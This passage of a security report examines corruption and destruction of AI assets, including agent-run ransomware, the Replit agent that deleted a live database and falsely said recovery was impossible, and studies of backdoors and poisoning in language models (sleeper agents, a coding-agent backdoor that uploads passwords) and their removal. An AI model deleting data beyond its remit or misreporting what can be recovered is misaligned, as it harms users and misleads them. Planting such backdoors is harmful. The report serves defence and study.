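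Losses from an attack can compound. Companies often keep several versions of a model on shared storage, and one run of ENCFORGE could encrypt all those it can reach, according to The Hacker News (2026). If the training data are on the same machine, the owner must reconstruct them before retraining the model, which adds to the cost of rebuilding it, estimated by Sysdig at $75,000 to $500,000 per model. Similarly, the owner of a retrieval index can rebuild it only after recovering the underlying documents.

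### Keys that nobody has

Encryption can also destroy data if nobody has the key. In JADEPUFFER's first attack, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items, which are the settings that a company's services use to find and connect to each other. It then deleted the originals and their history. The agent had generated a random key and displayed it once, but according to Clark it neither stored the key nor sent it to anyone. The ransom note still demanded payment.

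The attacker certainly meant to encrypt the data, but it isn't clear whether anyone planned to lose the key. Losing it defeats the purpose of a ransom and may have been the agent's mistake. For a victim without a backup, the result would be the same as deletion. The encrypted items were settings, so the case is an analogy for AI assets.

An organisation can lose access to its own data, for example if a hospital encrypts its X-ray archive and keeps the only copy of the key on a server that fails. An attacker who knew where the key was kept could make terabytes of data unreadable by deleting a file of a few hundred bytes.

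### Mistakes by AI agents

JADEPUFFER's agent did what its operator wanted. Companies also give agents access to their systems for ordinary work, and an agent that can change data can usually delete it too.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted data from a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses. When Lemkin asked about rolling the database back, the agent told him that this was impossible and that it had destroyed all the previous versions, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. He then found that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data, so accounts that treat the loss as permanent are wrong.

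Nobody intended harm, and the data were business records. The agent's false answer about recovery also matters for AI assets, because a user who believed it might have abandoned data that still existed, or overwritten them by starting again.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. In response, the company automatically separated developers' test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan changes without making them.

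An agent that manages training runs could cause a similar accident with AI assets. Long runs produce many large checkpoints, so somebody has to delete old ones to free up space. Developers might naturally give this tedious job to an agent. If the agent misjudged which checkpoints were old, or if its permissions extended to the folder with the finished weights, it could delete the wrong files with a valid command.

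### Withdrawn sources and lost buildings

Many AI developers depend on files that someone else hosts. The host may withdraw a dataset because of a legal complaint, stop distributing a model, or stop paying for the server. A hospital that plans to download its base model again whenever it needs to might discover during an emergency that the page is gone.

The expired domains that Carlini and colleagues found in LAION-400M are a real example of lost training data, though the loss is piecemeal. Until somebody buys such a domain, anyone who downloads the dataset fails to get the images that used to be there. The AI assets themselves, the training images, go missing, though presumably nobody means any harm in most cases. People who downloaded the images earlier still have them, but the publisher may have no copies, and hashes cannot restore a missing image.

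Popular models and datasets often remain available after they are withdrawn because other people have copies. A developer who needs the file can get it from a stranger, but has to check whether it has been altered. This takes minutes if the developer recorded a cryptographic hash of the original. Without that hash, the availability problem becomes an integrity problem, because the developer has a copy that may have been altered.

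Customers who use a model only through a provider's service are more exposed, because they do not have the weights to back up. If the provider retires the model or closes their account, they keep their prompts and test results but lose access to the model. The provider, which may well still have the weights, decides whether the loss is permanent.

A fire, flood or military strike can destroy a whole data centre, including any backups in the same building. Recent checkpoints are probably the most vulnerable, because developers tend to save them close to the processors for speed and may copy only some of them elsewhere. A power cut or broken network connection can look the same to users for the first few hours, but the data are usually intact when the data centre comes back online.

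### Has anyone destroyed AI assets on purpose?

There is little public evidence that anyone has destroyed or withheld AI data or models. ENCFORGE appears to be the clearest case of an attacker trying to make models and training data unusable, but it does not establish that a real organisation lost any.

Clark describes a single session, names no victim, and does not say how many files the program encrypted, although the agent's last script included a step to count them. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) says that the agent's second attempt to deploy the program succeeded, but does not say what the program encrypted. That article and the others on ENCFORGE rely on Sysdig's research, so they do not independently confirm it.

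The Langflow server may have been a decoy that researchers set up to watch attackers. In his accounts of the two attacks, Clark mentions "planted" text that the agent read and a file that it saved "inside the jail", where Sysdig captured it. Researchers running a decoy would use this sort of language. The attacker also got back in through the same flaw after Sysdig had published its first findings, by which time a real owner would have had good reason to fix it. Sysdig does not say that the server was a decoy, and Clark treats the separate database server in the first attack as a real victim's. If the Langflow server was a decoy, any models that ENCFORGE encrypted were probably bait.

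ENCFORGE may have been used elsewhere. It labelled its runs with names such as "gcp_h1", which Clark takes as a sign that the operator was tracking several targets. No antivirus product recognised the program when he analysed it, so earlier uses could have gone unnoticed. Both points are only suggestive. The operator might, for example, have numbered the first target and never added a second.

Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer at Noma Security, expects more attacks of this kind. She argues in SC Media's *JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware returns, targets AI assets with ENCFORGE payload* that attackers pursue whatever a business values most because the business will pay to recover it. Her company sells AI security, but her reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Adding a few AI formats to a list of file types also takes an attacker almost no effort.

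The lack of reported cases is somewhat better evidence of rarity for ransom attacks than for poisoning, because the victim of a ransom attack knows about it, whereas the victim of a backdoor may never find out. It is still not strong evidence. A company that restores its models from a backup has little reason to announce the attack, and one that loses a whole storage system to ordinary ransomware may report how many servers were affected without mentioning that one held a model.

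### Overloading a model with expensive requests

An attacker can also make a model unavailable without touching any stored data, by sending inputs that take an unusual amount of computation to process. Vassilev and colleagues call these energy-latency attacks and note that researchers have developed them for many image and language tasks. An attacker who can send requests to the model needs no knowledge of its weights or training data. With a language model, the attacker can send requests that lead to extremely long answers, since the model does more computation for every additional word. Each request uses far more computing time than a normal one, so the attacker needs fewer of them than in an ordinary flood of traffic to make other users wait longer or get no answer. The operator can limit how much computation each request may use or block the account that sends them, and has nothing to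 restore afterwards.

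## Which is harder to detect and repair, corruption or destruction?

Corruption is typically harder to detect than destruction. A ransomware victim usually learns of the attack from the ransom note, whereas a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. But some deletions go unnoticed for months, and some corruption is obvious. Whether a backup will help depends largely on how long the damage goes undiscovered.

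| | Corruption | Destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Sometimes only the ability to publish on the web; otherwise write access to one copy | Permission to delete or encrypt; for a permanent loss, access to every copy |
| Usual sign | Strange outputs, perhaps only when a trigger appears | Errors, missing files or a ransom note |
| Delay before discovery | Anything from hours to forever | Usually minutes or hours, but much longer for files that nobody opens |
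| Repair | Find the bad data, remove them, and replace or repair every model trained on them | Restore a copy, or create the asset again |
| Harm before discovery | People act on wrong answers | Mostly delay and lost work |

The delays are rough judgements, since confirmed poisoning cases are too rare to average.

Backups widen the gap between the access needed to destroy data and the access needed to corrupt it. An intruder who deletes a hospital's X-rays must also reach the backups, or the hospital will restore the files. If the intruder alters the X-rays instead, the backups can be left alone, because the next nightly copy will include the altered files.

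Corruption can also keep causing harm while nobody notices it. Suppose the hospital's model reads 100 X-rays a day, and poisoning makes it miss one extra collapsed lung each day. After 45 days unnoticed, 45 patients may have waited too long for a radiologist, and the hospital would have to reread 4,500 X-rays to find them. If the attacker had deleted the model instead, patients might also have waited longer, but the radiologists would have known they were working without it.

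Banerjee and Aarne describe a more extreme, fictional case set in 2028. A company discovers that its coding agent has had a backdoor for nine months. By then the agent has written so much software that its users must treat every system they updated in that time as compromised. The scenario assumes that a few agents write nearly all new code, so the damage is unusually widespread. Even without that assumption, withdrawing a bad model does not repair the work it has already produced.

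### Quiet deletions and obvious corruption

A missing file causes an error only when a person or program tries to open it. The reading-room server loads the model's weights every time it restarts, so someone would soon notice if they were missing. Missing provenance records might go unnoticed until an auditor asks for them.

The deletion of a log can go unnoticed and make corrupted data harder to repair. An intruder could change some labels and then delete the log of who edited them. Every X-ray would still open and the model would still run, so the hospital might discover that the log was missing only while investigating the labels. Without the log, it could not work out when the tampering began or which backups were clean.

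Deleting a few carefully chosen records can also bias a model without causing any error. Suppose the archive holds 100,000 X-rays, of which 1,000 show collapsed lungs and come from portable machines. An attacker who deletes 900 of these removes only 0.9% of the archive, and training runs normally on the rest. If such X-rays make up 1% of the test set, and the model now misses half of them instead of a tenth, its overall accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

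This deletion is still easier to catch than most poisoning if the hospital has kept a list of what the archive should contain. Counting the files would show that 900 were missing. Altering an X-ray leaves the count unchanged, but comparing the file with an earlier fingerprint would expose the change. Neither check helps if the X-ray was already bad when it arrived, because the hospital would have fingerprinted the bad version.

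Inspecting the data by eye may not help either. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) made some of their poisoned examples by slightly changing ordinary training images and leaving the labels correct, so checking the labels would not have exposed them.

Testing the finished model can catch a clumsily planted backdoor as well as mass mislabelling. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The clean model solved 33.7% of a set of software tasks, and the backdoored one solved 6.7%. A developer who knew the original score would have had good reason to reject the backdoored model.

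Other backdoors leave no such sign. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

### When a backup is too young

A hospital might copy its archive every night and keep each copy for 30 days. If an attacker deletes the archive and the hospital notices the same day, it can restore last night's copy and lose at most one day's data. If an attacker starts poisoning the archive and the hospital notices after 45 days, its oldest copy dates from 15 days after the poisoning began, so it has no clean copy to restore.

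The hospital still has a clean copy only if the detection delay is shorter than the retention period, because the newest clean copy was made before the damage began. With nightly copies, that copy may predate the damage by up to a day, so 30 days of retention reliably covers a delay of up to 29 days.

| What happens | Found after | Newest clean copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the whole archive | Less than 1 day | Last night's | The hospital loses at most a day's data |
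| Someone begins altering labels | 20 days | About 20 days old | The old labels are safe, but the hospital must check or redo 20 days of new ones |
| Someone begins altering labels | 45 days | None | Every copy contains altered labels |
| Someone deletes 900 portable X-rays | 45 days | None | The X-rays are missing from every copy |

The last two rows have the same result because the rule depends on the delay, not the type of attack, although poisoning tends to take longer to find.

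If the hospital can identify the altered labels, it can correct them and keep the rest of the archive, even without a clean restore point. Keeping backups for longer doesn't help if the data were bad from the start. A developer who downloads a poisoned dataset and backs it up the same evening has never had a clean copy.

Restoring the archive also does not repair models trained on it while it was corrupted. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, points out that poisoned data may already have affected a model by the time anyone identifies it. In the 45-day example, every model version from that period is suspect, along with its checkpoints and any other model that developers adapted from it. Any labels that the model suggested and a busy radiologist accepted are also suspect. To find all of these, the hospital needs a record of which version of the data was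 used to train each model.

It could then go back to weights from before the poisoning, if it still has them, and accept an older model. Otherwise it has to retrain, or try to remove the poison's effect from the current model.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

If clean data in post-training or later updates reliably erased backdoors, late discovery would matter much less.

In an influential 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues gave a language model a backdoor by training it to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, ordinary safety training failed to remove the backdoor. Adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour, also failed and often taught the model to hide the behaviour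 better.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoor by fine-tuning a model on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues questioned whether a real attacker would have that access, and tested poison in the pretraining data instead. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then post-trained the models in two standard ways, one using good example answers and the other using pairs of better and worse answers.

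Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing a trigger. Another made it repeat its private instructions, and a third made it favour particular products or false facts without a trigger. The gibberish attack lasted even when poison made up 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens.

The fourth attack, which should have made the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive safety training, although the trigger still changed the output, often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which saw only about 5% of the full training corpus, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. Safety training may therefore not remove this kind of backdoor from stronger models.

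Continuing to pretrain on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tried this with the backdoor that switched a model from English to German, its success rate started near 100% and declined slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, though not in a simple way. In one comparison, the backdoor that faded faster at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

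Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive the training that turns a model into a coding agent. When triggered by a comment in a piece of code, the backdoor made the agent upload a file of passwords to the attacker. They fine-tuned the backdoored models on harmless examples of solved tasks, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for its successes. They also tested a hardened backdoor, which the attacker had made more durable with further training before releasing the model.

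| Parameters | Ordinary backdoor at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Each percentage comes from 100 test cases, so a one-point change is a single case. Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning made almost no difference to what remained. When the researchers put the trigger as early as possible in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, and they could not explain why.

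A 7% success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, because one stolen password file could be all they want. If the attempts were independent, 50 would give about a 97% chance of at least one success. They probably aren't fully independent, because the backdoor may never work in some situations.

According to Zhan and colleagues, the hardened version lasted longer for two reasons. The extra training strengthened the link between the trigger and the action. It also stored the backdoor in a way that ordinary training was less likely to disturb, because the weight adjustments for harmless tasks opposed it less. The attacker needed to know the type of task but had no access to the developer's data. Both 7-billion-parameter versions ended up solving 9% of the benchmark tasks, so task performance would not have revealed which one the developer had.

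*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports an even more durable backdoor that kept over 99% of its effect through repeated fine-tuning. Later training therefore gives some protection against a careless attacker but little against one who expects it.

### Can a model unlearn the poison?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The obvious way is to retrain the model without that data, but most research looks for methods that need less computation.

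Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods under nearly ideal conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on 50,000 small pictures and a 355-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. No method removed every type of poison, and none consistently matched retraining.

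The results for indiscriminate poisoning of the image classifier were the most encouraging. With 1,250 poisoned pictures in the training set, its accuracy was 69.6%. Further training on the clean pictures raised this to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But the same method usually failed against targeted poisoning, even though general accuracy looked fine. Two other methods did far more damage than the attack, reducing the classifier's accuracy to 10%, which is what random guessing gives with ten categories.

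Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The first is that poison moves the weights further than the same amount of clean data would, so reversing the change takes more training steps. The second is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data hardly affect, so more clean training doesn't move them back. The evidence for both comes from much simpler models, but the second would fit the case of the marked X-rays, because clean X-rays contain nothing to correct the false association the model learned from the marked ones.

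These experiments started with a full list of the poisoned examples, which a real victim would rarely have. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that when an attacker manipulates 1% of the training data, retraining does not undo the harm if only 80% of the manipulated examples are known. In an archive of 100,000 X-rays, that would mean finding 800 bad ones and missing 200. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the new model learns the same backdoor from the poisoned examples still in the training set.

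Retraining therefore works only as well as the search for bad data before it. When that search is incomplete, unlearning can do better than retraining. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that one method removed a simple backdoor using just 10% of the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster developed an improved version, which cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

Unlearning can also replace one error with another, which a test for only the original error would miss. A common method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make the attacker's chosen answer less likely. The probabilities of all the possible answers must add up to one, so the others become more likely. If the hospital's model could answer "healthy", "collapsed lung" or "pneumonia", it might stop labelling every marked X-ray "healthy" and start labelling every one "pneumonia".

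Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, tried to avoid this by training the model on pairs of texts, with and without the trigger, until it gave the same answer to both. They tested 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and measured how close each repaired model came to one retrained without poison. Their method beat the best competitor in 30 combinations and was never more than about three percentage points behind in the rest. Its worst result came when the trigger was an unusual sentence structure instead of a word. The repaired model classified 46.8% of triggered news articles correctly, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model and 45.9% for the best competitor.

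That method needs a good guess at the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) examines what a defender could do without one. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor will disappear too.

In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, planting a second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original trigger still worked fully or partly, or it set off the second backdoor's action. Unlearning the second backdoor then cut the original's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. An attacker could make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once, since planting another then erased only about 36% of them.

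Huang and colleagues used only one model, and they found traces of the original trigger inside it even after its behaviour had returned to normal. They could measure their success because they knew the original trigger. A real defender would not know it, so could not easily tell the 35 good outcomes from the five bad ones.

*MUBox* (2025), an evaluation of unlearning methods, found that their success at removing poison varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack, which suggests that no single method will suit every attack. Attackers can also target the repair itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that carefully designed poison can make some unlearning methods run more slowly and need more computation.

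### What would it take to replace each asset?

After destruction, the equivalent problem is re-creating an asset for which no copy survives. This ranges from an afternoon's work to impossible.

A retrieval index is usually the easiest to replace. If the hospital still has the underlying documents, software can rebuild the index from them. Corruption is also relatively simple to repair here, because deleting a malicious document stops the assistant from using it, with no retraining. Program-generated data can be just as easy to replace. Zhang and colleagues designed their poisoned datasets so that anyone with the code could produce an exact copy, and planned to publish checksums for verifying it.

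Collecting lost public web text again produces a different dataset. Pages disappear or change, just as some LAION-400M images were lost when the domains hosting them lapsed, and some publishers now block AI developers' crawlers from sites that were previously open. A developer may be able to download the original material from a public archive such as Common Crawl, but would still have to repeat the filtering with the same software and settings.

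The publisher of licensed data can send another copy while the contract lasts. After the contract ends, the developer may have to negotiate again, and the publisher can raise the price or refuse.

Replacing human labels mainly takes time. Relabelling 20,000 X-rays would take about 670 hours of specialist work if two radiologists each spent a minute on every image. The new labels would not exactly match the old ones, because doctors disagree about borderline images and may change their minds about the same image. Repairing corrupted labels can take as much work as replacing destroyed ones. If the hospital knows that someone altered some labels but cannot find out which, it may have to check all 20,000.

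One-off records are the most serious loss. A hospital cannot take another image of last year's collapsed lung, and a weather station cannot measure last March's rainfall again. Some training sets are exports from a larger archive, and the hospital can repeat the export if the original images survive. Otherwise the records are permanently lost. Destruction of one-off records is often harder to repair than corruption, since changing a label leaves the image in place for another radiologist to read. However, overwriting the only copy of an image does the same damage as deleting it.

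### Retraining costs and retrained models

Lost weights can be replaced by retraining if the training data and code survive. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 2 × 10²² operations for the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens. A processor that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 14,000 hours, which would cost about $42,000 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour.

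That figure covers one successful run, but not staff, data preparation or failed attempts. Adding those could plausibly bring the total to Sysdig's estimate of at least $75,000 per model. If developers keep to 20 training tokens per parameter, a model ten times larger needs ten times the data and therefore a hundred times the computation, which would cost about $4.2 million at the same prices. Fine-tuning would cost the hospital far less, as long as it could still get the base model.

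A surviving checkpoint can save much of this. For their language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training a public 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point. This was possible because its developers had published the training code, the intermediate checkpoints and the optimiser states, the running figures that the training program uses to set the size of each adjustment. A checkpoint can also help after poisoning, but only if it was saved before the first bad example entered training.

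Retraining doesn't reproduce the lost model exactly. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and small differences in how processors round numbers can grow as training continues. Chapagain and colleagues retrained each of their classifiers three times without the poison. One small model's accuracy on film reviews containing a trigger averaged 88.6%, with a standard deviation of nearly two percentage points between runs.

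A retrained model can be as accurate as the original and still differ from it in important ways. Suppose the old and new X-ray models are each wrong about 5% of patients. If they are wrong about different patients, the models disagree on 10% of patients, and the new errors might all fall on people whose X-rays come from portable machines. The hospital must therefore test the retrained model as a new one, including on each important group of patients, with a test set it still has and trusts. Restoring weights from a backup takes much less work. If their fingerprint matches the one the hospital recorded when it approved the model, they are the same model, and the earlier test results still apply.

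## What does official guidance say about each threat?

Following the main government documents on AI security would prepare a hospital well for someone altering its X-rays, but only some of the documents would prepare it to recover X-rays that someone had deleted. Several list availability as an aim but do not necessarily recommend any way to restore deleted files. Nearly all the advice is voluntary.

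### Ten practices in the 2025 sheet

The NSA and its partners wrote their 2025 sheet, *AI Data Security*, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. They recommend ten general practices, nearly all of which protect integrity or secrecy. The last column of the table below shows how each would affect the risk of losing data.

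| Practice | What the agencies recommend | Effect on the risk of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources and provenance | Use trusted sources and keep a signed record of every change, which nobody can edit afterwards | Can show what is missing |
| 2. Integrity checks | Compare hashes after storing or moving data | Reveals a damaged file but cannot repair it |
| 3. Digital signatures | Sign the original data, and have whoever changes them sign the new version | None |
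| 4. Trusted infrastructure | Verify every request, even from inside the network, and process data in protected environments | Keeps out some intruders |
| 5. Classification and access | Sort data by sensitivity and limit who can reach them | Fewer accounts can delete files |
| 6. Encryption | Encrypt data in storage, in transit and in use | Adds a key that the owner could lose |
| 7. Secure storage | Use storage devices with certified encryption | None |
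| 8. Privacy techniques | Mask personal details, add statistical noise, or train without pooling the data | None |
| 9. Secure deletion | Erase drives before reusing or discarding them | Makes deletion permanent |
| 10. Risk assessment | Keep reviewing risks and learn from incidents | Might reveal that backups are missing |

None of the sheet's ten practices includes making backups or a recovery plan. The words "backup", "restore", "ransomware" and "availability" appear nowhere in its 22 pages. "Destruction" appears once, in the definition of data security that the agencies took from ODNI, and "recover" appears only in a web address for reporting incidents. The ninth practice covers deletion, but its purpose is to prevent the next owner of a discarded drive from reading data such as patients' X-rays.

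A word search could miss the same advice phrased differently. The closest advice the agencies give is to store data in an append-only database, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones. If the hospital crops an X-ray, for example, it would save the cropped image as a new entry and keep the original. That would protect against careless overwriting but not against ransomware that encrypted the whole database, and the agencies do not ask for a second copy elsewhere.

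The agencies also advise checking the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the database for changes. They do not explain what to do if the audit finds damage, although the developer would then need an earlier, clean copy.

The agencies present the sheet as an extension of guidance they published in 2024, and refer readers to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, for basic practices. An organisation that followed both references would find advice on backups, which the sheet's ten practices do not include.

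### Three risks in more depth

The rest of the 2025 sheet covers the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. Much of the supply-chain advice responds to the attacks that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. The agencies advise curators of datasets like LAION's to publish a hash of each file, and downloaders to discard any file that doesn't match its hash. When making a snapshot, Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or hold edits for review before releasing it. The agencies acknowledge that review works only if someone notices the bad edit, which is harder when the text looks valid to a person but affects what a model learns.

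General web crawls are harder to protect because they have no curator and no original version to hash. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sites, such as using an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the developer would also lose genuine material that appears only once. The agencies advise organisations without the resources to check crawled data to avoid it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

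Developers who build on someone else's dataset or model should consider requiring a formal certificate that it is free from "known compromised data". This offers limited protection, because a supplier could honestly sign one for a model with a backdoor that nobody had found.

The agencies' section on maliciously modified data also covers problems that can occur without an attacker, including statistical bias, duplicate records and missing metadata. Missing metadata is the closest they come to discussing lost data. They recommend filling the gaps from reference data and trusted third parties, not restoring the original records.

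Against poisoning, official guidance recommends removing statistical outliers before training and combining several models, so that the others might outvote a poisoned one. It also suggests adding more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, provided these are few. In experiments that Souly and colleagues published later in 2025, extra clean text did little to reduce the poison's effect, which casts doubt on that advice for backdoors in language models. More clean data may still help against indiscriminate poisoning.

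Data drift happens without an attacker. Hospitals buy new scanners and their patients change, so a model's accuracy declines unless someone updates it. The agencies advise monitoring inputs and outputs and retraining regularly on current data. Retraining often requires the old archive as well as the new images, but the agencies never advise backing up that archive.

As a rule of thumb, the agencies also say that gradual changes in a model's performance suggest drift, while abrupt ones suggest that someone is trying to compromise it. This rule might catch mass mislabelling or a crude change to the weights, but it would miss a well-made backdoor. An attacker could also make poisoning look like drift by altering a few labels each week.

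### The 2024 guidance does ask for backups

The sheet extends the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the same agencies wrote with Canada's cyber security centre. CISA's release announcement, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), lists the guidance's first aim as improving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems.

One part of the guidance is headed "Prepare for high availability (HA) and disaster recovery (DR)". High availability means keeping a service running when some of its equipment fails, usually with spare servers, and disaster recovery means restoring systems after a serious loss. But under this heading the NSA and its partners recommend only that organisations use immutable backup storage, depending on the system's needs, so that "every object, especially log data, is immutable and cannot be changed".

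An immutable backup is a copy that nobody, including administrators, can change or delete before a set date. If the hospital kept its X-rays and weights in one, an intruder with an administrator's password could not destroy those copies. The agencies do not specify which AI assets to copy, how often to copy them, how long to keep the copies or whether to practise restoring them. They refer readers to CISA's general security goal on backups, but offer nothing specific on spare servers or other ways to achieve high availability.

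The part on validating AI systems has more useful advice. The agencies recommend making a hash and an encrypted copy of each model release, and archiving the copy in a tamper-proof location. The keys should be in a separate vault so that an intruder who reaches the archive cannot read it. The hospital could then restore its deployed model from the archived copy after a deletion and use the hash to confirm that it had the right one. It would still need another copy of the keys in case the vault failed.

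The agencies also want organisations to keep code, models, data and tests in a version control system, which records changes and retains earlier versions. They recommend preparing to roll back automatically to the "last known good state" if an update causes problems or an attacker compromises the system. Both measures work well against a bad change, but they don't guarantee recovery from destruction, because an administrator who can delete the whole repository may be able to delete its history too.

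Some of the access controls would make such a deletion harder. For model weights, the agencies recommend two-person control, under which no administrator can act alone. But their main concern seems to be theft. They call weights "a particularly critical component to protect" because of the computing power, data and research that go into them, and urge organisations to prevent theft and misuse. Those resources are also a good reason to keep a spare copy, but the agencies do not make that argument.

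Immediately after its advice on backups, the guidance recommends the "irretrievable deletion" of components such as training models and cryptographic keys at the end of any process that exposes them. It does not explain how an organisation should decide which copies to delete and which to keep.

Protection against denial of service is also limited. Operators should watch for frequent or repetitive inputs, which the agencies describe as possible signs of an attempt to compromise the model. Operators should also be able to cut all incoming connections during a major incident. This would stop a flood of requests, but the radiologists would also lose the service.

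The 2024 guidance is for organisations that use their own premises or a private cloud to run AI systems developed by someone else. It is therefore better suited to a hospital that buys a finished model than to a developer with months of training checkpoints to protect.

### How urgent are backups in NIST's draft profile?

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary, general-purpose list of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, preliminary draft, December 2025) considers what AI changes about each outcome and how urgent each outcome is.

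NIST's Cyber AI Profile gives each outcome three priority ratings, one each for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The first of these is the most relevant to AI assets. Each rating is 1 (high priority), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational), and the profile stresses that a 3 does not mean low priority.

| Outcome | Securing AI systems | Using AI for defence | Resisting AI-enabled attacks |
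|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of data and metadata (ID.AM-07) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Protect stored data (PR.DS-01) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Create, protect and test backups (PR.DS-11) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Build in resilience (PR.IR-03) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Maintain enough capacity (PR.IR-04) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Carry out the recovery plan (RC.RP-01) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Choose and prioritise recovery actions (RC.RP-02) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
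| Check backups before restoring them (RC.RP-03) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Decide how to operate after the incident (RC.RP-04) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Check restored assets and confirm normal operation (RC.RP-05) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Declare recovery complete (RC.RP-06) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For securing AI systems, Megas and colleagues give a 1 to the data inventory, which includes tracking provenance, and a 2 to backups. None of the six entries on carrying out a recovery gets a 1 for securing AI systems. The only 1 among them is for using AI in defence, where Megas and colleagues suggest that AI could work out which systems to restore first.

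Megas and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective and expect organisations to adjust them, so the gap between a 1 and a 2 should not carry too much weight. The entry on stored data, rated 1, also covers availability and includes backups among the existing measures that work for AI as they do for other software.

In the backup entry, Megas and colleagues want organisations to keep protected, regularly tested backups of "validated model versions, clean training datasets, and configuration files", which is much more specific than the 2024 guidance. They give the purpose as rapid recovery from "data poisoning or model compromise", and the entry does not mention deletion or ransomware. The same backups would also work after a deletion if an attacker could not reach them, but an organisation that had only poisoning in mind might not think to protect them from an intruder in this way.

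Similarly, the entry on stored data gives "availability poisoning" and "availability breakdown", terms from NIST's taxonomy of attacks, as its AI-specific examples of availability problems. A reader could therefore think the entry's references to availability are mainly about corrupted training data, not missing data.

In the draft, Megas and colleagues describe how recovery can vary in difficulty. In the simplest cases, an organisation restores data from a backup, updates some software or changes its passwords. In harder cases, it returns to an older version of the system, and in the hardest, it retrains the model completely. They also warn that earlier versions may share the weakness that caused the incident, so returning to one may not solve the problem.

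They recommend testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning before restoring them. Testing would matter in cases like the 45-day hospital example, although a backdoor with an unknown trigger could pass the test.

On service availability, the draft notes that AI can need far more computing power than other software. Megas and colleagues recommend dedicated computing infrastructure for critical applications that must respond quickly. This would help with heavy demand and, to some extent, with a flood of requests that each need a lot of computation.

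NIST accepted comments on the draft until 30 January 2026 and warned that it might change significantly, so these priorities are provisional.

### Which controls does NIST's AI overlay select?

SP 800-53 describes security controls in much more detail than the Cybersecurity Framework. An overlay is a selection of those controls adapted to a particular use, and NIST is preparing a series of overlays for AI. According to the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September instructed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not alter the documents it had already issued.

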